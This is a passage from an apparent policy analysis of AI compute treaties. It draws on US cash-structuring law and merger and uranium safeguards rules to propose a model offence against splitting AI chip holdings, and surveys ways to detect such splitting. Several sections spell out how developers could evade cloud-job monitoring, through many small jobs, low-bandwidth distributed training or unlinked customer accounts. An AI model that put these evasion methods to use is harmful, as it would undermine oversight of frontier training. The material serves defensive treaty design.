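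The unlimited count for models causes the most trouble for people who make small changes. Someone who adapts a freely available model on a laptop might use 10^18 FLOP, but if the model took 3 × 10^25 to train, the total for the adapted version would be far above any proposed treaty threshold. The one-third test exempts such people. A treaty could instead exempt them with a fixed allowance, for example by requiring a declaration only when one party's own additions to a line of models exceed 10^21 FLOP over all rounds of training. A hundred companies could still add almost 10^23 FLOP between them while each stayed within the allowance, unless the treaty also combined the additions of companies working to a common plan.

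## Making deliberate splitting an offence

A holder who knows the rules can arrange its chips to fall just outside any distance limit, ownership test or look-back window that a treaty sets. US law on cash reporting addresses this problem with two rules. The first specifies which of a customer's transactions a bank must add together. The second, which Congress added in 1986, makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the first rule would not have combined them. The government has sometimes enforced the second rule badly, so its history is useful to anyone drafting a similar offence for compute.

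### The bank's duty to add up

A US bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury. The Treasury could have required customers to report too, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), but it chose not to. A customer who splits a deposit therefore breaks no reporting duty, which is why Congress needed a separate offence.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* tells a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if three things are true:

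- The bank knows that they are by or for the same person.
- They total more than $10,000 in cash paid in, or more than $10,000 in cash taken out.
- They happen on one business day.

All of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank, and weekend deposits count on the next business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon has deposited $11,000, and the bank must report that total if it connects the two deposits. The count restarts each business day, and deposits at different banks never count together.

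The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which runs the reporting system, has ruled that separately incorporated businesses don't count together just because they have the same owner. The answer depends on all the circumstances. FinCEN later described an earlier ruling as specific to a person who owned three companies and regularly paid the expenses of some from the account of another. Similar evidence would help with chips, since three supposedly independent server rooms probably belong together if one company pays all their electricity bills.

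### Breaking the law when no report is due

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure a cash transaction to evade the bank's reporting requirement, or to attempt or help with this. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another law or the splitting was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

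The offence covers much more than the adding-up rule. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on each of several days to avoid a report. The bank doesn't have to add the deposits together, but the customer has still committed the offence. The FFIEC, a council of federal bank regulators, confirms that a customer can commit the offence without the total passing $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

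Suppose a shopkeeper has $27,000 in cash:

| What the shopkeeper does | Largest total at one bank in one day | Cash report due? | Offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits it all on Monday | $27,000 | Yes | No |
| Deposits $9,000 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday to avoid a report | $9,000 | No | Yes |
| Deposits $9,000 at each of three banks on Monday to avoid a report | $9,000 | No | Yes |
| Deposits $9,000 at each of three branches of one bank on Monday to avoid a report | $27,000 | Yes, if the bank makes the connection | Yes |
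| Deposits $9,000 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday because that is what the shop took each day | $9,000 | No | No |

The cases in the second and last rows look the same to the bank because they differ only in the shopkeeper's reason. A bank that suspects structuring must file a different report, on suspicious activity, once the amount reaches $5,000. The bank may therefore report both shopkeepers to the Treasury, even though one has done nothing wrong.

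### What must the splitter know?

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino said it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque without a report, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. Ratzlaf bought cheques for $9,500 each and used them to pay off $76,000. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one cheque each, but cancelled when staff said this would require a report.

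A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring. He admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, but argued that he hadn't known that avoiding them was illegal. In January 1994 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government had to prove he knew structuring was a crime, because the penalty clause then applied only to someone "willfully violating" the law.

The majority also thought that people split payments for reasons that aren't obviously wrong. One of its examples is a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week because a report might prompt a tax audit. Others might fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. An 1873 ruling had allowed a debtor to pay $20 with two $10 cheques to avoid a two-cent stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more. The dissenters replied that anyone convicted of structuring knows that the government regulates large cash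 transactions and has set out to keep information from it.

Congress sided with the dissenters in September 1994 by giving the structuring offence its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove that the customer split the transactions, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000, and meant to evade the report, but not that the customer knew splitting was illegal. On the government's reading in *Ratzlaf*, a business owner who deposits $9,500 in cash twice a week to avoid an audit therefore commits a crime, even if the business is honest and pays all its taxes.

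### Seizures from lawful businesses

The government can also seize the money involved through a civil process, without a conviction. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined how criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used this power. The auditors randomly sampled 306 of the 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 that involved civil seizures mainly for structuring. They dropped five that didn't fit and couldn't classify another 23.

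In 252 of the remaining 278 cases (91 percent), the auditors found no evidence that the money came from a crime or was used in one. Most of these cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. Investigators established tax violations in only 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, or about $74,000 a case.

Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. In the 235 cases with usable documents, 89 percent of the files listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. But 29 percent also listed some above $10,000, which is unusual for someone trying to avoid reports. Only six files showed that anyone had interviewed the owner before the seizure. In 54 cases, owners later gave explanations that investigators could have checked, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could carry. The auditors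 found no evidence that investigators had considered these explanations in 43 of those cases.

Many of the owners had broken the law as Congress wrote it. In 141 of 229 interviews, the owner knew that large cash transactions required a form and admitted to staying below $10,000 on purpose. In its defence, the IRS said that the offence applies even when the money comes from a legal source. A narrower offence would therefore have spared many more of these businesses than better investigations would have.

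Agencies' financial stake in forfeitures may have made matters worse. Seized cash went into a Treasury fund, and other agencies that took part in an investigation could ask for up to 80 percent of the proceeds. By September 2015 officials had approved $25.3 million in payments to them, or 44 percent of everything forfeited in structuring cases since fiscal 2012. Only one of the 252 owners took a case as far as a judgment, and she won because the government had filed too late.

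The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing money from legal sources except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations involving civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in 2015. The Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that it would keep defending the structuring laws and enforce them under the narrower priorities it adopted in 2015.

In July 2019, Congress limited when the IRS can seize property for structuring. Under the statute on GovInfo, the property must have come from an illegal source or been split to hide another crime. The IRS must try to find and notify the owners within 30 days of the seizure. If an owner asks for a hearing, the IRS must return the property unless a court holds one and finds probable cause, normally within 30 days.

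These limits apply only to seizures by the IRS. Other agencies can still seize money under the older rules, and splitting legally earned money to avoid reporting is still a crime. Prosecutors seem to use the offence sparingly. In July 2026, TRAC, a research group that tracks federal prosecutions, listed four convictions for fiscal 2026 on its page *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

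### A threshold that has stood still

The reporting threshold was still $10,000 in August 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, although it dates from the 1970s and inflation has brought many more ordinary payments within its range. Several people want to raise it:

- A Senate bill of October 2025 would set it at $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025).
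- The House Financial Services Committee (2026) called the current thresholds outdated in a letter in June.
- Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported in July that the Treasury might act, although a related rule proposal had left the increase out.
- In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds that would depend partly on how long a bank had known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

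None of these plans had taken effect by early December. The rules are much stricter near the Mexican border. PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware* describes an order that made certain money-services businesses there report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, up from $200 in an earlier order. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the $1,000 rule applied to businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico as of September.

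A compute threshold would become outdated faster. As chips improve, a single ordinary server may exceed 16 H100-equivalents, and more honest holders would be near the threshold. The treaty should therefore require reviews of the threshold on a fixed schedule, because a structuring offence becomes harsher every year that the threshold stays the same.

### Purpose or effect?

The structuring offence depends on purpose. Other rules deal with splitting by its effect, or use purpose only to decide what counts together.

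The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013) requires shops and other businesses to report more than $10,000 in cash received in one transaction or in "2 or more related transactions". If a jeweller sells the same customer a $6,000 watch in the morning and a $7,000 necklace in the afternoon for cash, the jeweller must report $13,000, regardless of why the customer made two purchases.

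The rule for travellers who carry cash across the border combines a fixed period with a test of intent. They must report more than $10,000 carried "at one time", which the eCFR defines as one calendar day, or several days if the traveller spread the cash out to evade the report. Someone who takes $9,000 abroad on Monday and another $9,000 on Tuesday need not report it if the trips were unrelated, but must report $18,000 if the aim was to avoid reporting. This avoids a gap in the bank rules, under which a customer can commit the offence although no report was ever due.

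US merger law works in a similar way but doesn't make the avoidance itself an offence. Under section 801.90 of the merger rules, officials disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid notification, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. Companies that should have notified can then face civil penalties for each day they failed to do so. In 2016 Canon bought Toshiba's medical business by paying for options while a specially created company held the voting shares. The US government alleged that this was a device to avoid notification, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each to settle.

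The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) avoids questions of motive by using distance. US utilities must often buy electricity from small renewable plants, but only from those of up to 80 megawatts, so a developer has a reason to present one large solar farm as two small ones. FERC adds together plants that have affiliated owners, use the same energy source and stand on the same site. For years, plants more than a mile apart counted as separate, and utilities complained that developers were placing them just beyond that distance. In 2020 FERC adopted three bands:

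- Plants a mile apart or less are on the same site, and the developer can't argue otherwise.
- Plants ten miles apart or more are on separate sites, and nobody else can argue otherwise.
- Between those distances, FERC presumes that the sites are separate, but a challenger can rebut this with evidence such as shared equipment, a common grid connection, or construction within the same 12 months.

The middle band is the useful part for compute, because it spares inspectors a detailed inquiry unless somebody has evidence. The outer limit would be a mistake, because chips can work together at any distance and a splitter could evade a ten-mile limit by putting the second hall beyond it.

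If the only consequence is that the holder must declare its chips, the rule can apply whenever splitting has the effect of keeping them below the threshold, since an honest holder loses little by filling in a form. A fine or a prison sentence should require proof that the holder split the chips for that purpose. Banking law was harsher, and honest businesses lost their money over a missing form.

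### A model clause

The clause below is meant for a national law that carries out a treaty with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents per site, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. (It would do nothing about a government that splits its own chips, because that government would have to prosecute itself.)

The first step is to define the prohibited act:

> 1. No one may divide, move, transfer, disconnect or separately buy AI chips to avoid a declaration, or knowingly help anyone do so. Holding fewer chips is not an offence.

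The words "separately buy" cover a company that spreads its chips across ten cities from the start. The ban on disaggregation in Scher and colleagues' draft does not seem to cover such a company. The second sentence protects anyone who decides 16 chips are enough or sells the rest outright. The word "knowingly" protects a landlord who rents out a room without knowing why the tenant wants it.

Next comes the choice between purpose and effect:

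> 2. Chips that one party directs count together if they are less than one kilometre apart. Otherwise, they count together if they have operated at one site since the reference date, or if the party bought them under one plan. The reason for separating them does not affect the count. The authority may impose a penalty only if the party knew of the duty to declare and would not have separated the chips if that duty did not exist.

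The reference date should be earlier than the signing of the treaty. It would be unfair to punish somebody for splitting a cluster before splitting was illegal, but it would be fair to require them to declare the cluster afterwards.

The last sentence defines the guilty purpose. A firm that moved half its chips for cheaper electricity, and was also glad to avoid an inspection, pays no penalty if it would have moved them anyway. The clause doesn't require the firm to know that splitting is illegal, so it follows Congress rather than the majority in *Ratzlaf*. But sellers could print a warning on every invoice, which would settle most complaints that the rule is unfair. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks tell customers about the structuring offence, but it withdrew the proposal the following year.

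The authority will rarely find a confession, so the third step is a presumption that the holder can rebut:

> 3. The authority presumes that purpose if the party separated a set of chips above the threshold in the 90 days before a reporting date, left no part above the threshold, and still directs all the parts. The party can rebut the presumption with records made at the time that show another sufficient reason. The authority must hear the party before it decides. The presumption does not apply in a criminal trial.

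All three facts must be present. A holding just under the threshold is very weak evidence of deliberate splitting, weaker than a $9,900 deposit is of evading bank reporting, because an honest laboratory with two standard H100 servers has exactly 16 chips.

Then the clause needs a penalty:

A party that splits its compute to stay below the declaration threshold is fined up to twice the value of the chips it failed to declare. A party that did not have that purpose pays nothing but must declare within 30 days. Prison is possible only if someone also lied to the authority or used the chips for banned training. The authority may seal chips before a hearing, which must take place within 30 days. All fines go to the general budget.

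Sealing the chips is a serious step if they run a hospital's scanners, so the authority could monitor them instead. Doing neither before the hearing would be risky because, on the draft's assumptions, 40 H100s could complete about 10^23 FLOP of training in 30 days, ten times the level at which monitoring begins. Sending the fines to the general budget removes the reward that American agencies had for seizing cash.

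A fine of twice the value of the chips may not deter a company that expects to earn billions from a model. The threat of prison and of losing the use of its chips probably matters more to such a company.

A safe harbour tells honest holders how to stay out of trouble:

> 5. No one commits the offence by separating chips after giving the authority a complete list of the chips they direct and the location of each chip.

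The offence exists to ensure that information is supplied, so a holder who has already supplied it has done no harm. Holders gain little by abusing this exemption, because paragraph 2 still counts their chips together. A false or incomplete list does not qualify for the exemption.

The final step lets holders ask first:

> 6. A party may describe a planned arrangement and ask whether it complies. The authority must answer within 30 days. If it misses this deadline, it may not penalise the arrangement as described, but it may still count the chips together. The authority publishes its answers with names removed.

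FinCEN's 2005 ruling was an answer of this kind. A financial institution had asked how closely it should watch for structuring over several days, and FinCEN published its reply without naming the institution. The deadline is meant to prevent cases like that of Summit Petroleum, which waited more than five years for the EPA's answer. Publishing the answers will also show splitters what they can do without being penalised, but paragraph 2 limits this drawback, since a ruling on penalties doesn't exempt anyone from declaring.

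### A laboratory and a firm

Two invented cases show how the clause would work. The firm in the second has a reporting date of 1 January.

| | University laboratory | AI firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 H100s in a hospital and 10 in a physics building 3 km away | 40 H100s in one hall until 25 December, then 14, 13 and 13 in halls 20 km apart |
| History | Bought two years apart, with separate grants | All in one place until a week before the reporting date |
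| Who directs them | The university | The firm |
| Count under paragraph 2 | 10 and 10 | 40 |
| Presumed purpose under paragraph 3 | No | Yes |
| Result | Nothing to declare | Must declare all 40, and faces a fine of up to about $2.5 million |

The laboratory doesn't have to explain itself. If the treaty added up everything one owner holds, the university would have to declare 20 chips, but it wouldn't have committed an offence. If the physicists wanted 20 chips but bought only ten because they didn't want inspectors, that would also be lawful, since they would hold fewer chips. But if they bought 20 and put half in a basement two kilometres away to stay under the limit, the 20 would count together as one purchase, and an email giving that reason would expose the university to a fine.

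The firm might say it had to move because its landlord had cut the power supply. If it can produce a letter from the landlord dated November, and no single hall with enough power was available, it pays no penalty but must still declare 40 chips. Its explanation would be hard to believe if the new leases ran out on 10 January and all three halls were still being used for the same job.

If a firm waited until August to split its cluster, the presumption wouldn't apply, and the authority would have to prove the purpose of the split before it could fine anyone. The 40 chips would still count together, because they had once operated at one site and the firm still directed them. The firm could avoid declaring them by selling 26 outright. But if it sold those 26 to two friendly companies and kept running its own jobs on them, it would still be directing all 40 and would have to declare them.

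## Finding holdings that have been split

A rule that counts related chip holdings together only helps once someone has noticed that they are related. Suppose the company with 15 H100s in each of ten cities holds each room through a separate subsidiary with an unrelated name. The rooms are far too small to stand out on satellite images, and an auditor who visits one sees a lawful holding. But the company still needs suppliers, staff, banks and network connections, and investigators can use records of these to link the rooms.

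### Purchases and registers

Sales records are the first place to look for split holdings because they exist before anyone installs a chip. Even when each buyer has installed exactly the chips it bought, a dealer's records may show that ten small companies each ordered 15 chips in the same month, through the same contact and at a bulk discount.

Rahman considers large purchases by private firms easy to detect in market economies. Training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at sites below the treaty draft's original limit would take about $441 million of hardware. Splitting makes training less efficient, so it requires more chips, which makes the purchase easier for an auditor to detect. But the two sites needed to exceed the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cost only about $1.6 million, probably too little to attract attention.

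A register of serial numbers makes missing chips easier to trace, and future chips could also help prove where they are. A chip would answer a coded message from a server at a known location, and the delay would show the chip's maximum distance from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. A reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km away. This would expose a chip registered in Leeds but running in Singapore, but an auditor couldn't use it to determine whether 150 chips in Leeds are in one building or ten. Many chips already in use lack the firmware for such checks. Split training can also use a mix of chip models, so a developer could supplement registered chips with older ones that nobody tracks.

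The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would set a location requirement for exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reported on 18 November that negotiators were working on the act as part of the annual defence bill. The act would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before a predictable visit, as they could before a year-end count.

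### Customers, staff and payments

Cloud companies and landlords can compare their customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the November 2026 export rule requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from China and the other countries the rule covers. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers changes in use after export, so checking customers only at sign-up isn't enough.

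The export rule depends on where a customer's parent company is. Under a declaration rule, an auditor looking for splitting also needs to check whether customers have the same parent. Ten subsidiaries of an American developer would pass the export check even if they were splitting one cluster between them.

According to Seferis and Fist, cloud companies already collect billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and device identifiers. An auditor could search these for matches between accounts. Some matches are weak evidence of a split holding, since one bookkeeper may serve dozens of unrelated firms. A laptop that starts jobs in all ten rooms, or one company paying for all the chips, is much stronger evidence.

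Inspectors at one site can find evidence that leads them to the others, such as a maintenance schedule or a list of network addresses. With some newer methods, training continues when a site drops out, so Rahman advises inspectors to coordinate their visits across the suspected network.

### Adding up jobs in the cloud

Seferis and Fist have worked out a more systematic method for rented compute. It rests on five assumptions:

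- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run the largest training jobs.
- These companies can measure each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central authority. Seferis and Fist say this happens only partially so far, and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate.
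- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. The method counts as a success if it stretches an evasive run to three years or more, by which time better models should have overtaken the result.

The cloud company first sorts jobs by whether they are training, accepting the customer's word if the customer declares that a job is. Otherwise it compares three figures with set limits: the job's total compute, its compute per second, and the speed of the links between its servers. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, one that reaches one or two is "potentially training", and one that reaches none is "non-training". Adding fake activity to make a training job look like a weather forecast can't lower its classification, because the extra activity can only increase these figures.

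The second step adds up one customer's suspicious jobs: first those that run one after another, then those that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and finally both kinds together. If the total compute or the average speed reaches the limit, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a frontier model would take at least three or four years to train. For a run of 10^26 FLOP and a minimum of three years, that comes to about 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 1,070 H100s at full 16-bit speed. Suppose a developer wants to finish such a run in 100 days. Ignoring the extra compute that splitting requires, the method would give these results:

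| How the developer splits the run | Each job | Does the method flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 one-day jobs, one customer | 10^24 FLOP, at 11 times the speed limit | Yes |
| 12 parallel jobs, one customer | 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the speed limit | Yes, if the jobs exchange enough data |
| 12 parallel jobs under 12 unconnected names | The same | No |
| About 1,460 parallel jobs, each on one eight-chip server, one customer | 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP, under all three limits | No |

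Splitting a run into consecutive jobs fails because each job has to run as fast as the whole. The third row shows how much the method depends on knowing who the customer is. The algorithm starts from a single customer ID, so it never compares jobs registered under different names. It needs rules that link every account to whoever controls it, and a shared number for each corporate group so that two cloud companies can recognise the same customer.

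The last row shows a gap in the sorting step. The algorithm adds up only jobs it has already marked as potential training, so it never counts very small jobs. Seferis and Fist acknowledged that detection becomes harder if developers can use many small jobs, but they expected each part of a frontier run to be large.

The case for the method rests on assumptions. Seferis and Fist didn't test it on real workloads, and they note that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. Nobody knows how many splitters it would catch or how many honest customers it would flag.

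### Jobs that barely communicate

Seferis and Fist say the method would fail for parallel jobs that exchange almost no data. They cite experiments that cut communication about 500-fold, but these used only four servers with eight H100s each and models of up to a billion parameters. They argue that a frontier run would still send detectable amounts of data at regular intervals even after a thousandfold cut.

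Rahman's later work makes this less reassuring. In Rahman's cheapest setup for 10^25 FLOP, the sites synchronise every 19 training steps and compress the data they send by a factor of about 150. Together, these measures cut traffic by a factor of roughly 2,850, so each site needs less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average upload speed of an American home connection. A developer can also vary the timing of this traffic or route it through intermediaries. Rahman rates the effectiveness of monitoring internet traffic as very low.

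Unlike an internet provider, a cloud company knows which job is sending the data. But two jobs may exchange updates through a third computer without contacting each other directly, so the company should also look for shared destinations. Developers might also train parts of a model separately and combine them at the end, which would leave little traffic to find until then. As training needs less communication, evidence about ownership, payments and staff becomes more important.

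### Holdings just below the threshold

An auditor can also look at all holders together. If unusually many have just under the limit, some are probably arranging their holdings to stay below it. No such data exists for chips, but economists have studied how companies respond to the US merger threshold.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) examines what happened after Congress abruptly raised the threshold for notifying the government of a merger in 2001, from about $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann compared newly exempt deals with larger deals that companies still had to report, to account for general changes in merger activity. Among the newly exempt deals, antitrust investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes nearly all of the rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny.

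Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) raises the concern that the study's sample includes many enormous mergers, which may not be a good comparison for small ones. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objects that the results don't show whether the extra mergers harmed competition. That objection matters less for a compute treaty, whose drafters mainly need to know whether a threshold changes behaviour. But the companies in the study may have bought more small competitors without splitting anything.

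*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) provides more direct evidence of deliberate arrangement. It reports about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the thresholds for antitrust review. These deals more often included extra pay for the target's managers or contingent payments, such as a bonus if later sales are good. Such terms let the parties assign a lower value to the deal itself. A chip buyer could do something similar by renting part of a cluster from a friendly company instead of buying it.

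Bunching just below a threshold shows that some holders are avoiding it, but not which ones. Suppose neighbouring values suggest 100 deals in that range and the auditor finds 140. Even if all 40 extra deals were deliberate, the other 100, or 71 percent of the total, would be innocent. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, examined below-threshold purchases of listed companies, whose size the buyer is unlikely to have manipulated. Those mergers also reduced research spending and competition, so small deals can matter even when nobody is evading the threshold.

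An earlier version of that study, *Stealth Mergers* (2024), shows why a buyer might want to stay below the reporting threshold. US agencies investigated about 8.4 percent of the deals reported in 2020 that were up to $50 million above the threshold, but didn't investigate unreported deals below it.

Bunching tests also miss holdings that stay below a threshold because the threshold measures the wrong thing. US merger reporting rules depend partly on the book value of a company's assets, which leaves out most intangible assets, such as software developed in-house. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, conclude that thousands of acquisitions go unreported for this reason. A threshold based on processing speed that ignores memory has the same fault, and the sites it misses may be too far below it to show up as bunching.

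Standard servers hold eight H100s, so many holdings would fall just below a limit of 16 chips even without the treaty. An auditor should therefore compare the number of such holdings before and after the treaty, or with the number in a country that has a different limit. A limit between the standard sizes, such as 20, would make splitting easier to detect, because an honest laboratory would rarely have 19 or 20 chips.

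### False alarms

Seferis and Fist would rather inspect an innocent customer than miss a dangerous training run. They argue that the extra inspections are manageable because few companies can pay for frontier training. But their method could flag an ordinary business that briefly rents 1,100 H100s, and a treaty with a limit of 16 H100s would involve thousands of holders.

When splitting is rare, even an accurate test mostly flags companies that aren't doing it. Suppose 10,000 companies hold chips below the threshold and ten of them are splitting their holdings. A test that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would list about 209 companies, about 200 of which aren't splitting.

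The authority should start with a letter asking who controls the chips and why they are in separate places. If the answer doesn't match the purchase and payment records, it can ask for documents and then visit. American tax investigators seldom asked for an explanation before they seized cash from lawful businesses. If several independent signs suggest that a holding has been split, or if somebody might move the chips, the authority can skip the letter and inspect immediately.

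### Records below the threshold

No one can add up small holdings if companies keep records only of large ones. Seferis and Fist suggest that, under a law requiring reports at 10^26 FLOP, companies sort jobs by whether they reach 10^24, so that they notice jobs at 1 percent of the reporting level. The same ratio applied to the monitored level of 10^22 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft gives 10^20. Sixteen H100s reach that in about 1.75 hours on the draft's assumptions, so cloud companies would have to record most serious AI jobs.

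This should be manageable if cloud companies only have to keep the records, not send them anywhere. They already need the customer's identity, the number of chips and the start and end times for billing. They would also have to record the speed of the job and the volume of data going in and out. Records of finished jobs must be kept too, because Seferis and Fist's algorithm counts only jobs that are running or booked, so a customer who booked one stage at a time could keep earlier stages out of the total.

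How long to keep the records depends on how patient a developer might be. Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run that makes sense before newer technology overtakes it:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the logarithmic yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent growth rates, T is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed yearly growth to 6 percent for hardware efficiency, 50 percent for software efficiency and 3 percent for spending, T would be about 740 days, or just over two years. A treaty that slows AI progress therefore makes slow evasion more worthwhile, and weakens the assumption that a three-year delay makes a run harmless. Keeping records for at least five years would leave time to investigate after a two-year run.

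**Confidentiality.** The records would reveal how much compute each developer uses, which competitors would like to know. Seferis and Fist propose replacing legal names with identifiers and leaving out code and training data. This protects small customers better than large ones, because anyone in the industry could guess who was renting 50,000 chips. Cloud companies should therefore send their reports to the authority, not to each other, and only the authority should be able to match identifiers to names.

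### More sites, more informants

Each additional site brings in more people who might report it. Suppose each site has a 1 percent chance per year that somebody reports it, independently of the others. With *n* sites, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^n. Rahman's estimates of how many sites a developer would need then give:

| Training run | Sites | Chance of a report within a year |
|---|---|---|
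| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 2% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 29% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | Almost certain |

The 1 percent figure is invented, and the sites wouldn't be independent, since one trusted crew could service many of them. An electrician may also not know that a room is part of something larger. But the direction of the effect is right, and a memory limit or a low chip limit strengthens it. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against firms, though not against states.

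Informants risk their jobs, so a reward may encourage them to report. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a reward programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security for reports of illegal chip exports. IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the bill says the programme is modelled on one at the US Securities and Exchange Commission that has helped to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the House version would give informants 10 to 30 percent of any collected fine above $1 million. Foreigners could qualify, and informants could sue an employer who retaliated.

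The Senate unanimously passed its version in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), a press release from a sponsor's office. On 11 June, whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) described the bill as pending in the House, and it does not appear to have become law since.

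The bill covers export violations, so it wouldn't reward someone who reported an undeclared cluster inside the United States. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs. That programme should also cover split holdings, because an employee may know that a second server room exists without knowing what runs there.

The bill's $1 million minimum would be too high for such a programme. Under the model clause, the maximum fine for hiding 17 H100s would be about $1.06 million, so an informant would get nothing if the authority imposed even a slightly lower fine. For the firm that hid 40 H100s, the maximum fine of $2.5 million would earn the informant $250,000 to $750,000. The reward could come from the general budget, which receives the fines under the model clause, so that the investigating agency still gains nothing by imposing fines.

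## Treaties that add up small amounts across a whole state

Sales records and informants expose split holdings one at a time. A treaty can also require each government to report one total for all the small holdings on its territory. Nuclear agreements require this for uranium, and two treaties on nuclear explosions define when several blasts count as one.

### Uranium in small stores

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally kept full accounts of uranium only once it was pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), a template for further agreements with individual states, also covers uranium at earlier stages, such as the concentrate that mines sell. Under Article 2.a.(vi), what a state reports depends on how much is at each location:

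- **More than 10 tonnes:** the state reports the location separately, with the quantity, chemical composition and use.
- **More than 1 tonne, up to 10:** the state adds up all such locations and reports the national total if it exceeds 10 tonnes.
- **1 tonne or less:** the location never counts.

| What the state holds | What it reports |
|---|---|
| One store of 12 tonnes | That store |
| Two stores of 4 tonnes | Nothing, because they total 8 |
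| Three stores of 4 tonnes | A national total of 12 |
| One store of 11 tonnes and two of 4 | The 11-tonne store only |
| Twenty stores of 0.9 tonnes | Nothing, although they total 18 |

The fourth row assumes that the national total covers only the smaller stores, which is the natural reading of the text.

Splitting 12 tonnes among three stores therefore hides where the uranium is but not that it exists. Under the first tier alone, a state could keep 100 tonnes undeclared by splitting it among ten stores. With the second tier, it would need at least 91 stores, one holding 10 tonnes and 90 holding 1 tonne each.

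The national total does not include locations, but the agency can ask the state to clarify it. Inspectors may visit any location the state has identified under this article, so it seems they can visit the 4-tonne stores only after the state identifies them. The protocol's rule for mines is clearer. The state reports each mine's location and capacity but gives production only as a national total, and it must provide an individual mine's production on request.

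Another provision covers operations that extend beyond one site. The agency can ask who works at any location outside a declared site that it thinks "might be functionally related" to that site, and what they do there. It doesn't have to prove the connection first, and the state must make every reasonable effort to answer. With the same power, an inspector who found an unexplained network address in a declared data hall could ask about a server room across town.

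The protocol also adds up small shipments of this uranium for non-nuclear uses over a year. It counts exports together only if they go to the same country, but counts imports together wherever they come from. A state that sends 9 tonnes to each of three countries therefore reports nothing, while a state that receives 9 tonnes from each of three countries must report all 27. A chip treaty should total both exports and imports across all trading partners.

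Spreading material over several countries makes each national total smaller. The IAEA's version for Euratom, the European nuclear community, adds up the smaller stores for "the States as a whole". If three member countries each had one 4-tonne store, their combined 12 tonnes would be reportable, although no country's 4 tonnes would be reportable alone.

### Ceilings on exemptions

The IAEA's older standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, limits small holdings as well as counting them. A state can ask the agency to exempt some nuclear material from safeguards, but under paragraph 37 the exempted material in the whole country may never exceed:

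- 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium and of depleted uranium with an enrichment above 0.5 percent
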